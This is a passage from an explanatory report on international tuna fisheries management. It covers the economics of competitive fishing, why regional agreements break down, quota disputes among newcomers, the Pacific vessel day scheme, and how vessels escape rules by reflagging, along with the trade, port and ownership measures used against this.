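Here *ab* is 0.45, so the country goes on fishing until the remaining fish amount to about 0.82 times its catch. Under joint management, the countries apply this rule to their combined catch and leave a share *ab* of the stock, or 45 percent. Rivals apply it only to their own catches and take the others' as given. With *N* rivals the stock is *Nc* + *R*, and the share left in the water is:

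*ab / (ab + N(1 − ab))*

The stock settles at the size where growth exactly replaces the catch. When *a* is 0.5, this long-run stock equals the share left in the water.

| Who decides | Long-run stock (unfished = 1) | Long-run yearly catch, all countries together |
|---|---|---|
| Joint management | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 rivals | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 5 rivals | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 10 rivals | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Ten rivals take 92 percent of the stock every year and end up with less than a third of the catch they could have had, even though each is doing the best it can given what the others do.

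The values of *a* and *b* are chosen for easy arithmetic, and the model makes several important simplifications. *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Alderborn and Marín-Solano, 2025) lists some of them. The countries are identical and cannot pay one another to fish less. The logarithm makes a catch of zero infinitely bad, so no country in the model would accept a complete closure, although real governments sometimes do.

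The model also leaves out the cost of fishing. Fleets stop when fish become so scarce that the catch is worth less than the fuel, and this protects cheap species better than expensive ones. This may partly explain why skipjack, the cheapest of the main tunas, has stayed abundant even though many countries fish it, while southern bluefin was severely depleted.

Another assumption is that countries respond only to the current stock and ignore how others behaved in the past. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, dropped this assumption and found that cooperation can last under some conditions. For example, countries may hold their catches down as long as everyone else does, and return to all-out fishing if somebody cheats. This threat deters cheating only if countries can detect it. In the southern bluefin fishery, almost ten years passed between the first direct evidence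 of hidden fishing and an estimate of its size.

### Why large agreements tend to come apart

Some states join an agreement and others stay out. Economists study this with coalition models, in which the members act as if they were one country and each outsider acts alone. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

With the numbers used above, if five countries all cooperate, each catches about 0.050 a year in the long run. If one leaves, the other four act like a single country facing one rival. The country that leaves takes half of the total catch and the four members divide the other half, so its catch doubles to 0.103 and each member's falls to 0.026. With no agreement at all, each of the five would catch 0.024, so the remaining four gain almost nothing from their restraint, and each would do better by leaving too.

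This result is quite general. Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite a 2006 proof by Kwon that, however many countries fish the stock, no coalition of more than two is stable if they all choose their catches at the same time. Larger coalitions can be stable if members commit first and outsiders have to adapt. Alderborn and Marín-Solano found a stranger exception, for governments that give the present extra weight over every later year. In one of their examples, an agreement among all five countries is stable if each government counts future benefits at about half their normal value or less. Ordinary long-run impatience, by contrast, makes cooperation harder.

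*Stability and Success of Regional Fisheries Management Organizations* (Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues, 2008) uses a more realistic model, in which fishing has a cost that differs between states. States first decide whether to join a commission and then how much to fish. Members maximise their joint profit by letting only the cheapest fleet fish, and they share the proceeds. An agreement can hold if its total profit is at least the sum of what each member could earn by being the only one to leave, because there is then enough money to persuade every member to stay. For each number of states, the economists drew 50,000 random sets of costs and counted how often this condition held.

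| States fishing the stock | Chance that an agreement of all states is stable | Profit lost if nobody cooperates | Share of that loss which stable agreements recover, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| 3 | 78% | 26% | 87% |
| 4 | 35% | 34% | 55% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 49% | 9% |
| 10 | 0% | 59% | 3% |

Agreements were more stable when states had different fishing costs, because members gain more when a high-cost fleet lets a low-cost one fish in its place. When all states had the same costs, no agreement among more than two states held. Cheaper fishing and higher fish prices made agreements less stable by increasing the reward for staying out.

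The model generously assumes that governments would scrap their whole fleet in return for a share of somebody else's profit, which few would do. Yet the Atlantic commission has 56 members, and bluefin has recovered greatly under its management. The model leaves out the main reasons for this, because its outsiders can fish freely and sell their catch at the same price as everyone else, whereas real outsiders may find ports and markets closed to them. Its results are best read as a forecast of what happens when members cannot exclude outsiders. Pintassilgo and colleagues similarly conclude that the outlook for the commissions is bleak if governments cannot suppress unregulated fishing.

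Members of a commission can free-ride too, since a country that signs the agreement and hides its catch still enjoys the benefits of membership. In 2004, *The conservation and management of highly migratory and straddling fish stocks*, from the United Nations food and agriculture agency (FAO), repeated the explanation two late-1990s studies had given for the near-breakdown of the southern bluefin commission, which particularly emphasized free-riding by non-members. Two years later, the review of Japanese market data found the large hidden catch, much of which probably came from a member's own fleet. Non-members did also fish for southern bluefin, and CCSBT (2023) estimates their unreported catch from 2007 to 2020.

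### The new-member problem

The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement also requires a commission's members to make room for newcomers who have a "real interest" in the fishery and accept the rules. This was meant to bring free-riders into the commission, but in 1997 the economists Kaitala and Munro pointed out that it could produce another kind of free-riding.

FAO explains the argument with an example in which four states take over a depleted stock and cut their catches for seven years so that it can rebuild. At the start of the eighth year, a fifth state asks to join, promising to obey every rule and wanting a proportional share of the catch at no charge. If the four agree, the newcomer gets the same return as they do on an investment it did not help make. If the four expect enough newcomers before they begin, their share of the recovered stock may be worth less than what they could earn by fishing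 competitively from the start, in which case they will not cut their catches.

*The New Member Problem*, an earlier study by Pintassilgo, tested the argument with a computer model of Atlantic bluefin. In the model, the best plan for the eastern stock was to stop fishing for five years and then catch 40,000 tonnes a year. Newcomers did not threaten cooperation at the start of the plan. Cooperation was worth $503 million to the distant-water fleets already in the fishery, compared with $30 million if it failed. Those fleets would still have gained from cooperating if newcomers had later taken 90 percent of the longline quota.

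The incentives changed once the stock had recovered, because there were now plenty of fish to compete for. From then on, cooperation was worth $635 million to the distant-water fleets, and all-out competition was worth $386 million. If newcomers took somewhere between 30 and 50 percent of the longline quota, these fleets would do better by breaking the agreement. A commission may therefore find it easiest to agree on restraint when the stock is badly depleted, and face its hardest disputes after it has rebuilt the stock.

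Pintassilgo compared two remedies. One was to make newcomers buy quota from existing members, at about $27 million for a longline share equal to 1 percent of the total catch. This would compensate the members who had rebuilt the stock, and only efficient fleets would find entry worthwhile. The other was a five-year waiting period, which raised the value of the fishery to the existing distant-water fleets by only about 7 percent at a 4 percent discount rate and did not remove the incentive to free-ride.

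Buying quota is the better solution in theory, but it is hard on poor countries that have little money and no history of distant-water fishing. They would have to pay the countries that created the scarcity. Two commissions for other North Atlantic fish gave newcomers what was left over. In 1999 the northwestern commission told prospective members that its stocks were fully allocated and that they should expect little beyond new fisheries and a small quota for "others".

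### Newcomers and rising claims since 2025

The Atlantic bluefin fishery has reached the stage at which Pintassilgo's model predicts trouble. In November 2025, the Atlantic commission let Mauritania, Namibia, Panama and Senegal into the fishery, and the European Union gave up part of its share to make room, according to the industry body Europêche. Europêche complained that European fishers had made "tremendous efforts" and were getting less additional quota than they had expected. It called the decision a worrying precedent and objected especially to Senegal's allocation, citing problems with how that country manages its tropical tuna quotas.

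The agreement still held, partly because members raised the total limit by almost 20 percent at the same meeting. With that increase, a member can lose up to about a sixth of its percentage share and still catch as many tonnes as before. Newcomers will be harder to accommodate if the limit stops rising, and the agreement will be tested most if the limit has to fall.

Southern bluefin members had a similar opportunity and did not take it. At their meeting in Bali in October 2025, Indonesia asked to raise its quota from 1,366 tonnes, or 6.6 percent of the total, to at least 3,000 tonnes a year or 15 percent of the future limit. Southern bluefin spawn in Indonesian waters, and Indonesia's fisheries minister argued that existing shares were unfair to developing countries. According to Mongabay, an environmental news site, Japan replied that shares should depend mainly on each member's past contribution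 to managing the stock and on the long history of negotiation. Other delegations pointed out that Indonesia had previously exceeded its quota. Members left the shares unchanged, and Indonesia said it would be "evaluating its participation" in the commission.

Scientists had recommended raising the total limit by 3,000 tonnes from 2027. Giving Indonesia its minimum would have used about 1,630 tonnes of that increase, so no other member would have had to reduce its catch. With an unchanged percentage, Indonesia would get only about 1,560 tonnes. The other members may have feared that one concession would invite more claims, or they may have doubted that Indonesia would really leave. Indonesia has some leverage because the stock has to pass through its waters to breed. But most of the fish end up in Japan, a fellow member, so an Indonesian fleet outside the commission might have trouble selling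 its catch.

The dispute over yellowfin in the Indian Ocean has lasted a decade. Members adopted a rebuilding plan in 2016 that required some fleets to catch less but set no overall limit and no fixed quota for each member. Several coastal states objected to later versions and argued that the distant-water fleets that had caught the most should make more of the cuts. Objecting is a lawful way to free-ride, because a member that objects keeps its seat and vote and benefits when others reduce their catches under a rule that does not bind it.

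In May 2026, members agreed on a total yellowfin catch limit for 2027 and 2028 and divided it into national quotas, according to Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing-industry news site. Because skipjack and bigeye were also covered, the commission became the first with allocation systems for all three tropical tunas. The agreement followed its scientists' finding that yellowfin was no longer overfished. As with Atlantic bluefin, members could settle their shares more easily when the stock had improved. Conservationists urged caution because of the long record of overfishing.

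Members can still use the objection procedure to opt out of the new quotas, and if a large fishing state does so, its competitors may follow. The allocation also expires after two years, so members that accepted a small quota can soon ask for a larger one.

Atlantic yellowfin shows how hard it is to agree on a starting point for quotas. Catches have long exceeded the overall limit, which countries have not divided among themselves. At a meeting in May 2026, reported by ICCAT, the European Union proposed basing quotas on catches from 2015 to 2024. Senegal objected that many developing countries had not yet built up their fisheries in 2015. Morocco preferred the most recent four years, when its own catches had been growing. South Korea wanted those who caught the most to make the largest cuts. The United States said it could not accept restrictions on the growth of its fishery, given its efforts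 at home to protect young yellowfin. Japan called this position incompatible with collective responsibility. Each argument has some merit, and each would give more fish to the country making it.

Basing quotas on past catches has another drawback. Fleets that expect quotas have a reason to catch as much as possible beforehand to build up a record, so negotiating how to share limits can itself lead to more fishing.

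### How Pacific islands sell days of fishing

Free-riding is much harder when the fish are in waters that a state controls. In *The role of social and technical excludability*, Finus, Schneider and Pintassilgo (2020) model the incentive to join a commission as depending partly on the size of the high seas relative to national zones. A group of Pacific island states has used its control over such zones to limit fishing and charge for it.

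The group is called the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, after a 1982 treaty. Its eight members are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. Tokelau, a territory of New Zealand, also takes part in the scheme. Their combined zones contain some of the world's richest skipjack grounds. Most are very small countries, and they used to negotiate separately with much larger fishing nations, which could play one off against another. The fees they received were a small percentage of the catch's value.

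Under the vessel day scheme, which began at the end of 2007, they sell time instead. For purse-seine vessels, it works as follows:

1. The members jointly set the number of days that purse seiners may fish in their waters each year, about 45,000 in all.
2. They divide the days among themselves with a formula based on past fishing and on where the fish are.
3. Each government sells its days to foreign fleets or to companies based in its own country, by negotiation or tender. The members agree on a minimum price, which rose from $6,000 a day in 2014 to $8,000 in 2015.
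4. Satellite trackers on the vessels show which zone they are in. Officials deduct the days a vessel uses from that state's allowance, and a day counts for more if the vessel is very large.
5. A government that runs short can buy days from another member. This is important because skipjack move east in El Niño years, and the fleets follow them.

The scheme limits fishing effort rather than catch, so crews have no quota to evade by misreporting the weight of their fish. They can still claim that they were not fishing on a particular day, and governments have argued over such claims, but a ship's position is much easier to check than the contents of its hold.

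The members also use their licences to influence what happens outside their waters. Island states' zones almost entirely enclose two areas of high seas, which no coastal state has the right to close. In 2008 the members agreed to license purse seiners to fish in their waters only if the vessels stayed out of both areas, and the condition took effect in 2010. A shipowner could refuse the condition and fish in the enclaves, but would lose access to far better grounds on every side. The licences also require vessels to carry an observer, keep all the tuna they catch and stop using fish aggregating devices for part of the year.

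Income from purse-seine access rose from about $60 million in 2010 to around $500 million a year by the end of the decade. Selling 45,000 days at $8,000 each would bring in $360 million, so many buyers must have paid more. In Kiribati, fishing licences have supplied more than half of government revenue in several years. Tuna prices were high early in the decade, so some of the growth would have happened anyway, but prices alone cannot explain an eightfold rise.

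Buyers have tested the group's resolve. In January 2016, the United States fleet had no licences to fish in the region because its owners wanted to give back fishing days they had agreed to buy. The islands still insisted on payment, and the boats returned some weeks later under a revised deal.

The coalition models suggest that an agreement among eight states should collapse, and each member is tempted to cheat by selling extra days below the minimum price. Several things reduce this temptation. Members can see how many days each has sold and used. Restraint also pays them directly, since scarcer days fetch a higher price, whereas a commission member that cuts its catch benefits only if the fish are still there later. Most importantly, outsiders cannot take advantage of this restraint without entering waters where the members can arrest them.

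A small group of states can therefore impose conditions on much larger countries if it controls something they all need and cannot easily get elsewhere. The lack of an alternative is essential. The same states' day scheme for longliners has had much less effect, because those vessels can catch more of their fish on the high seas and have less need of a licence. A fixed number of vessel days also does not guarantee a fixed catch, because crews catch more per day as they adopt better equipment. And scientists expect warmer seas to push skipjack further east, out of the islands' zones, which would give fleets less reason to pay for access or accept the conditions attached to it.

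## How do vessels escape the rules by changing flag?

The owner of a fishing vessel can escape a commission's rules by registering the vessel in a country that has not joined the commission, or in a member country that does little to enforce the rules. The owners of a large fleet of tuna longliners did this in the 1990s. Members of the Atlantic commission then stopped buying tuna from several of the flag states, and most of the fleet had given up those flags by 2003. Owners still change flags for other reasons, such as avoiding port inspections or fishing under another country's quota, which can be lawful.

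### How an open registry works

Traditional maritime states expect a ship's owner or crew to be their nationals, while open registries accept ships from foreign owners who pay a fee. According to *Off the Hook* (2020), a report by the campaign group Environmental Justice Foundation, the two groups disagreed when they negotiated the law of the sea convention, and the "genuine link" between ship and flag was their compromise. The convention does not define the link, so each registry decides what is enough.

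Some countries require vessel owners to be local, but their company laws let a foreigner own a "national" vessel through a local firm. This is one reason there is no agreed list of flags of convenience in fishing. WWF's *Flags of Convenience, Transshipment, Re-Supply and At-Sea Infrastructure* (2004), a draft paper by the consultants Matthew Gianni and Walt Simpson, cites one list of 28 countries and another of 32. Even landlocked countries, such as Bolivia and Mongolia, have registered fishing vessels.

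The flag state earns a fee, usually a small one. *The Changing Nature of High Seas Fishing* (Gianni and Simpson, 2005) found that a flag cost only a few hundred dollars. The four most popular registries, Belize, Honduras, Panama, and St Vincent and the Grenadines, together earned a few million dollars a year from fishing vessels. High-seas fishing under flags of convenience may have been worth a billion dollars or more. Even a small fee is attractive because the flag state bears almost none of the losses from overfishing. Policing a vessel on the other side of the world would cost far more than the fee, and a stricter registry would lose customers to a laxer one.

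The North Atlantic Fisheries Intelligence Group and INTERPOL's *Chasing Red Herrings* (2017), a report by fisheries crime investigators, describes registries that private companies run under contract. Many of these companies are in developed countries and work for some of the world's poorest states. The state often receives little or no revenue. International law relies on its officials to investigate the vessels that fly its flag, but in some cases they do not know which vessels those are.

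### How an owner changes a vessel's flag

Suppose that the owner of a longliner wants to leave a strict registry. A typical change of flag might go as follows:

1. The owner sets up a company in the new flag state. It is a shell company, with no business except to hold the vessel. Another company, in a country that keeps shareholders' names secret, may own the shell.
2. The owner sells the vessel to the shell company. The same person controls both sides of the sale, so nothing changes except the paperwork.
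3. The old registry removes the vessel and issues a deletion certificate to confirm this.
4. The new registry adds the vessel, often under a new name.

The beneficial owner, who ultimately controls the vessel and keeps the profits, stays the same when the flag changes. An investigator who looks up the vessel finds only a shell company. Dyhia Belhabib, a fisheries crime researcher, said in Mongabay's *Study aims to unmask fishing vessels and owners obscured by loopholes* (2023) that owners also use sham sales to hide their connection to a vessel with a record of labour abuse.

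Frequent changes of flag, known as flag-hopping, make it unclear which government should act. A government may also be unable to prosecute its own citizens for illegal fishing under a foreign flag if the flag state does not treat the conduct as a crime. The North Atlantic Fisheries Intelligence Group and INTERPOL report that owners can choose flags for this reason.

A registry's own rules may have little effect, as Honduras shows. Its registry either required owners to declare that their vessels would not fish for tuna or wrote the prohibition on the registration certificate. In 2003 it had 507 large fishing vessels. Gianni and Simpson found only six of them on the lists of vessels authorised to fish for tuna in the Atlantic, Indian and eastern Pacific oceans, and thought that many of the other 501 were probably tuna vessels. They could not check the register for the Pacific islands, where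 some of these vessels may have been fishing legally.

### How many vessels change flag or go untracked?

In July 2005, more than 1,000 fishing vessels at least 24 metres long flew the flags of 14 countries with open registries. The number had fallen from 1,449 in a 1999 WWF count, but the number of large vessels with an unknown flag had risen from about 1,100 to more than 1,600 by 2004. Some of the decline may therefore reflect worse records. Gianni and Simpson picked 30 of the vessels with unknown flags at random and traced 13, eight of which flew one of the 14 flags.

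Many owners chose flags of convenience from the start. Taiwanese shipyards built 51 large fishing vessels between 2001 and 2003, and all but one flew such a flag by the end of 2003. Not every vessel under these flags fished illegally, so the totals show only how many owners could have escaped the rules.

Researchers can now follow individual vessels through changes of name and flag. *Tracking elusive and shifting identities of the global fishing fleet* (Park, Van Osdel and colleagues, 2023) combines ten years of position data for about 35,000 vessels with more than 40 public registers. It estimates that potentially unauthorised or internationally unregulated vessels do about 17 percent of high-seas fishing, mostly in the western Indian Ocean and the southwest Atlantic. This is an upper estimate, because some vessels may have licences that their governments do not publish.

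The same study found that 116 states took part in reflagging and about 20 of them accounted for some 80 percent of cases, according to *Research Helps Unmask Shifting Vessel Identities in the Global Fishing Fleet*, a summary by Global Fishing Watch, the non-profit group that led the research. Most of the vessels had foreign owners. The busiest ports for reflagging were Las Palmas in Spain, Busan in South Korea, Zhoushan in China and Kaohsiung in Taiwan, so a few port authorities could check a large share of the changes. Belhabib was surprised that so much reflagging happened in port, because illegal operators often do it at sea. She thought many of the owners who reflagged in port might be seeking administrative or financial advantages rather than trying to escape detection.

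#### Vessels that do not broadcast their position

Studies like this depend on the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts a ship's identity and position to prevent collisions. Crews can switch it off, and many fishing vessels do not have to carry it.

In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) looked for the missing vessels with satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud. They trained a computer program to find vessels in images from 2017 to 2021 and compared the results with 53 billion AIS positions. Between 72 and 76 percent of the industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data.

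That figure shows how much fishing outsiders cannot track, rather than how much is illegal. Some of the vessels may have been broadcasting where satellites receive the signal badly, and others may have used a separate tracking system that only governments can see. The study's images also covered just over 15 percent of the ocean, mainly near coasts, while much tuna fishing takes place far from land.

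*Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* is a smaller study but more relevant to tuna. It covered almost 1.2 million square kilometres of the Pacific and Indian oceans. Longliners that did not broadcast their positions were fishing in much the same places as those that did, and there was no sign of a large hidden fleet in the parts of French Polynesia's and Kiribati's waters that the satellites imaged.

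### Import bans on flag states

In the early 1990s, members of the Atlantic commission began requiring imported bluefin to come with documents naming the flag of the vessel that caught it. The documents revealed how much fish was coming from countries outside the commission. In 1996 the commission told its members to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama. *Trade Measures to Combat IUU Fishing* (Hosch, 2016) calls these the first multilateral trade bans by any fisheries commission and describes how several flag states responded.

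| Flag state | Fish banned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | Bluefin (1996) | Joined the commission in 1998 and brought its fleet into line; the ban ended in 1999 |
| Honduras | Bluefin (1996), swordfish (1999), bigeye (2000) | Joined in 2001; the bans ended in 2002, but its tuna exports did not recover |
| Belize | Bluefin (1996), swordfish (1999), bigeye (2000) | Removed many vessels from its register; the bans ended in 2004, it joined in 2005, and some exports resumed |
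| Bolivia | Bigeye (2002) | Recorded tuna imports from Bolivia fell by 99.7 percent in a year; the ban ended in 2011 |

The bans on bluefin alone had a limited effect. It took about six years for tuna exports from Belize and Honduras to almost stop, but they fell sharply once the European Union and Japan also refused their bigeye in 2001 and 2002. These were the most profitable markets, and the vessels' owners had no good substitute for them. The fish and the money had never passed through the registry states, so these states lost little and had little reason to defend the vessels.

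According to Hosch, the number of large tuna longliners under flags of convenience fell from 248 in 1999 to about 30 in 2003. The bans contributed, but there were also too many longliners for the available fish, costs were rising, and Japan and Taiwan were paying to reduce their fleets. The value of the world's tuna imports from Taiwan rose by 21 percent between 2002 and 2004, which Hosch takes as a sign that Taiwanese owners had brought some vessels back under their own flag. If so, the bans had made Taiwan responsible for vessels that it could previously ignore.

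The registers are less encouraging. WWF found that between 1999 and 2003 the number of large fishing vessels under Belize's flag fell from 409 to 279, but the number under Honduras's flag rose from 416 to 507. The combined total for Bolivia, Cambodia, Georgia and Vanuatu rose from 70 to 184. Gianni and Simpson concluded that international efforts had so far made little difference.

Both findings can be true because Hosch's figures cover large tuna longliners and WWF's cover all large fishing vessels. The bans made flags of convenience unprofitable for vessels that depended on selling a few valuable species to a few rich markets. Other vessels could carry on or move to a flag that nobody had sanctioned yet.

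#### The cut to Taiwan's quota

The Atlantic commission next put pressure on Taiwan, where many of the owners lived. In November 2005 it cut Taiwan's bigeye quota for the following year from 16,500 tonnes to 4,600, after evidence that Taiwanese longliners had passed off Atlantic bigeye as fish from other oceans. Taiwan scrapped part of its longline fleet and tightened its controls, and the commission later restored the quota.

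The commission could impose this penalty because Taiwan took part in its work and had a large quota to lose. It could not have done the same to Bolivia. The penalty also punished legal Taiwanese vessels for what others had done, which gave the industry a reason to support stricter control of its own members.

### Blacklists and permanent ship numbers

The tuna commissions publish lists of vessels they have found fishing illegally. Members should refuse to license or register these vessels or let them land fish. Commissions also share entries, so that a vessel on the Indian Ocean list cannot avoid these restrictions by moving to the Atlantic. TMT, a non-profit fisheries intelligence organisation, also lists vessels for illegal fishing. Its listings for 2010 to 2022, including vessels it later removed, covered 972 industrial and semi-industrial vessels, a third of which flew China's flag (Le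 Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, 2026, *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets*).

The fishery for toothfish, a valuable Southern Ocean species, shows the limits of a blacklist most clearly. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* traced 72 vessels that took part in or supported suspected illegal fishing there between 1995 and 2009. In the first five years, the records show only one change of flag and no changes of name. Operators later adapted to tighter enforcement by changing flags, fishing grounds and ports.

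Six notorious blacklisted vessels kept fishing for years. One of them, the *Kunlun*, landed toothfish labelled as grouper in Thailand in 2015. The last two stopped only after the *Thunder* sank off São Tomé in 2015 and Indonesia blew up the *Viking* in 2016. Hosch credits cooperation between campaigners, Interpol and governments willing to patrol and share information. A blacklist makes a vessel harder to use only where officials act on it.

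A new name alone may also hide a vessel from somebody checking a blacklist. Commissions therefore keep lists of authorised vessels too, and a vessel on neither list is not allowed to fish. This is a better default because an unfamiliar name then counts against the vessel.

Permanent ship numbers deal with the problem more directly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, introduced them in 1987. A ship keeps its number until it is scrapped, even if its name, flag or owner changes, so an inspector can look up its history. But the numbers only help if vessels are required to have them. More than 60 percent of the vessels in the *Chasing Red Herrings* analysis of illegal fishing flew flags that did not require one.

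The Atlantic commission now generally requires IMO numbers for vessels of 20 metres or more. It also requires them for vessels as small as 12 metres that target bluefin, albacore or swordfish outside their own country's waters. Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF say the Atlantic commission is the only tuna commission that does not apply the 12-metre threshold to all eligible vessels fishing outside national waters. Even with full coverage, an IMO number identifies the ship but not who profits from it.

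### Port inspections

Fish must come ashore before it reaches a shop, and inspecting a vessel in port is cheaper and safer than boarding it at sea. The Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, requires governments to name the ports that foreign fishing vessels may use, inspect vessels there and turn away illegal catch. The port state can do this without the flag state's help. The agreement covers more than 100 countries, including China and all European Union members, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves, Reducing Opportunities for Illegally Caught Fish* (2026).

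Researchers working for Pew scored port states on their risk of receiving illegal fish, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The average fell from 2.40 in 2017 to 2.25 in 2023. Part of this improvement is automatic, because joining the agreement itself lowers a country's score. The vessel data also contain obvious errors, including a ship listed as more than a kilometre long. High-risk vessels still tend to visit countries with weak rules or enforcement, and this finding is more useful than the change in the average score.

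*More scrutiny of domestic fishing fleets at ports*, from the Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions, describes better evidence from a 2025 study led by Elizabeth Selig. The study followed vessels of more than 300 gross tons that fished on the high seas. Between 2016 and 2021, the share of their estimated catch that went to ports in member countries doubled. The distance to a port outside the agreement nearly doubled too, so avoiding inspection took more fuel and time. Both changes happened largely because more countries joined, but that is how the agreement is supposed to work.

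The study also found that some vessels may now be evading the rules by changing flag. The agreement sets inspection rules for foreign vessels and says that controls on a country's own fleet should be equally effective, but many governments have neglected those domestic controls. An owner can therefore avoid the stricter inspection by registering the vessel in the country where it lands its fish. The share of the estimated catch landed by vessels flying the port country's own flag rose from 31 percent in 2016 to 46 percent in 2021. Vessels that had changed flag made 30 percent more visits to member ports than in the years before the agreement.

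These figures do not prove that owners changed flag to avoid inspections. The owners may have wanted cheaper licences, for example, and better tracking may have revealed visits that researchers would have missed earlier. But the gap in the rules is large, because foreign vessels made less than 3 percent of the port visits that Pew's researchers identified in 2023. Equal inspections for domestic vessels would remove the advantage of changing flag, though they would give port authorities far more work.

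### The European Union's cards

The European Union decides by itself which countries' fish it will buy. If it thinks a government is failing to control illegal fishing, it issues a warning called a yellow card. If the government does not improve, the EU can issue a red card, which bans imports of fish caught by that country's vessels. The first red cards, in 2014, went to Belize, Cambodia and Guinea. Belize had joined the Atlantic commission nine years earlier to restore its reputation after previous import bans, but joining had not permanently solved the problem.

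By 2016 the cards had pushed several governments to improve their fisheries laws, but Hosch found no clear evidence that illegal fishing had fallen. Ten years later the evidence is still indirect. Le Billon and colleagues report that unreported catches worldwide have declined since the mid-1990s and suggest that trade measures such as the cards may have helped. They say another possible explanation is that operators have become better at passing off illegal fish as legal.

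A red card applies to all fish from a country's vessels, whichever fleet broke the rules, a weakness that the Atlantic bans largely avoided. An industrial owner can move to another flag, but a local fisher with a small boat cannot, so the people who caused the penalty may be the most able to escape it. Hosch also points out that the European Union can punish a country only as a flag state, so it cannot punish one for laundering illegal fish through its ports or factories.

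### European owners and Indian Ocean quotas

In 2026 the Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, and Kroll, an investigations firm, reported that European companies take about a third of the Indian Ocean's tropical tuna catch. Many of their vessels fly the flags of Seychelles, Mauritius, Kenya, Tanzania or Oman. Registering there gives the companies access to those countries' catch limits as well as the European Union's, according to European Interest's *European fishing companies are reflagging ships*. The European-owned fleet has grown to more than 50 purse seiners and supply vessels.

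Reflagging is generally legal. Europêche's tuna group, which represents the companies, says they pay taxes and licence fees and invest in local infrastructure. The European Commission says reflagging is a private decision and that it does not speak for vessels under other flags. Seychelles has had European-owned vessels on its register for many years, but Blue Marine says the use of Kenya's and Oman's flags is new.

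The timing suggests that companies changed flags to get more quota, because the European Union had agreed to cut its yellowfin catch by 21 percent. Glen Holmes of the Pew Charitable Trusts said that such limits may encourage companies to look for quota elsewhere. Reflagging harms the stock if a coastal state could not have used its full quota, because more boats then fish the stock and undo part of the European cut. If the state's own boats would have caught the fish anyway, reflagging changes only who earns the money.

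Reflagging also complicates the argument about fairness. Coastal states have asked for larger shares because distant-water fleets took most of the fish in the past. If European companies catch those larger shares under coastal flags, the coastal states may receive only fees, taxes and some jobs. That may still be a good deal for a country without its own purse seiners, but other members cannot judge it without knowing who owns the vessels.

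### Should governments have to name the real owners?

The main argument for naming beneficial owners is that penalties on vessels are too weak. A 2006 study cited by Le Billon and colleagues found that even if authorities caught 20 percent of offenders, fines would have to be 24 times higher to make illegal fishing unprofitable. At a more realistic detection rate of 5 to 10 percent, they would have to be 74 to 173 times higher. In the late 1990s, some toothfish operators abandoned vessels that authorities had caught and bought others. To deter owners, a fine or ban has to keep applying to them when they switch vessels.

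Commissions have been slow to require members to identify vessels' beneficial owners. *Combatting IUU Fishing and Improving the Long-Term Conservation of Fish Stocks* (Wold, 2021) examined four commissions, including the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and western Pacific tuna commissions, and found that none did so. The Atlantic commission's working groups discussed the subject in 2026. The Environmental Justice Foundation wants registries to refuse any vessel whose beneficial owner they cannot identify, and to withhold deletion certificates until owners have paid their fines.

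A registry that did this alone would probably lose business to its competitors, so the rule needs to apply widely. Some governments may also object on privacy grounds. Wold reports that Japan and South Korea have already cited privacy laws as a reason not to give the western Pacific commission detailed catch data.

The hardest problem is checking whether the named owner is the real one. Ghana forbids foreigners to own trawlers under its flag, yet Chinese companies control many of them through Ghanaian front companies, according to Le Billon and colleagues. They estimate that Ghana loses $14 million to $24 million a year in licence fees and penalties as a result. A rule that requires only a named owner would lead to many more front companies like these.

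The owner's home country is often better placed to check, because it has tax records and its courts have power over the owner. Oceana wants European Union governments to collect and publish data on who owns fishing vessels, including those under foreign flags. It says counting the foreign-flagged vessels would double the size of the European fleet.

### The case for the registry states

Registry states can argue that international law gives every country, coastal or landlocked, the right to register ships. A small state may reasonably object when the older maritime powers, which accepted the compromise over the "genuine link", later punish it for registering foreign-owned ships. Even the Environmental Justice Foundation, which wants to end flags of convenience in fishing, says that foreign ownership is not a problem in itself and objects instead to the secrecy. But the law of the sea also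 requires a flag state to control its ships, so sovereignty is a poor defence for a government that does not know which vessels it has registered.

The strength of the development argument depends on the country. A register can bring revenue to a state with few other exports, and a coastal state may also gain port business, jobs and a fishing industry that it could not afford to build alone. The argument is fairly strong for Seychelles or Mauritius, but much weaker for a state that has handed its register to a foreign company and receives almost nothing.

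The strongest complaint is about unequal treatment. By 2016, 48 percent of the countries that the European Union had carded were small island developing states. European Union members made up a quarter of the United States' own list of countries with illegal fishing problems, but the European Union does not card its own members. Hosch found that only three countries appeared on both the European and American lists. The United States had not banned imports from any of the countries it listed.

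The Atlantic commission also treated its members unevenly. In 1999 it banned imports of bluefin from Equatorial Guinea, a member that had caught fish without a quota. In the following decade, large members such as France and Italy had serious unreported catches of bluefin, but the commission did not ban imports from them.

Many of the owners also lived in richer places. Gianni and Simpson found that the European Union as a whole had more owners and operators of vessels under flags of convenience than any single country, and about half of the EU's were in Spain. Taiwan came next. Registry states are still responsible for the vessels they accept, but governments in Europe and Taiwan could have acted against the owners without waiting for Belize or Honduras to act.

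## Can a document that travels with the fish keep out illegal catch?

A vessel's owner can change its flag but still has to sell the fish. A catch document is an official record that follows a consignment from capture to final import, and governments that use one agree to refuse fish that arrives without it. Catch documents have worked best where a few importing countries buy most of the catch, compare the figures and turn away fish whose figures do not match. They have done much less to stop smuggling or the sale of illegal catch close to where it was caught.

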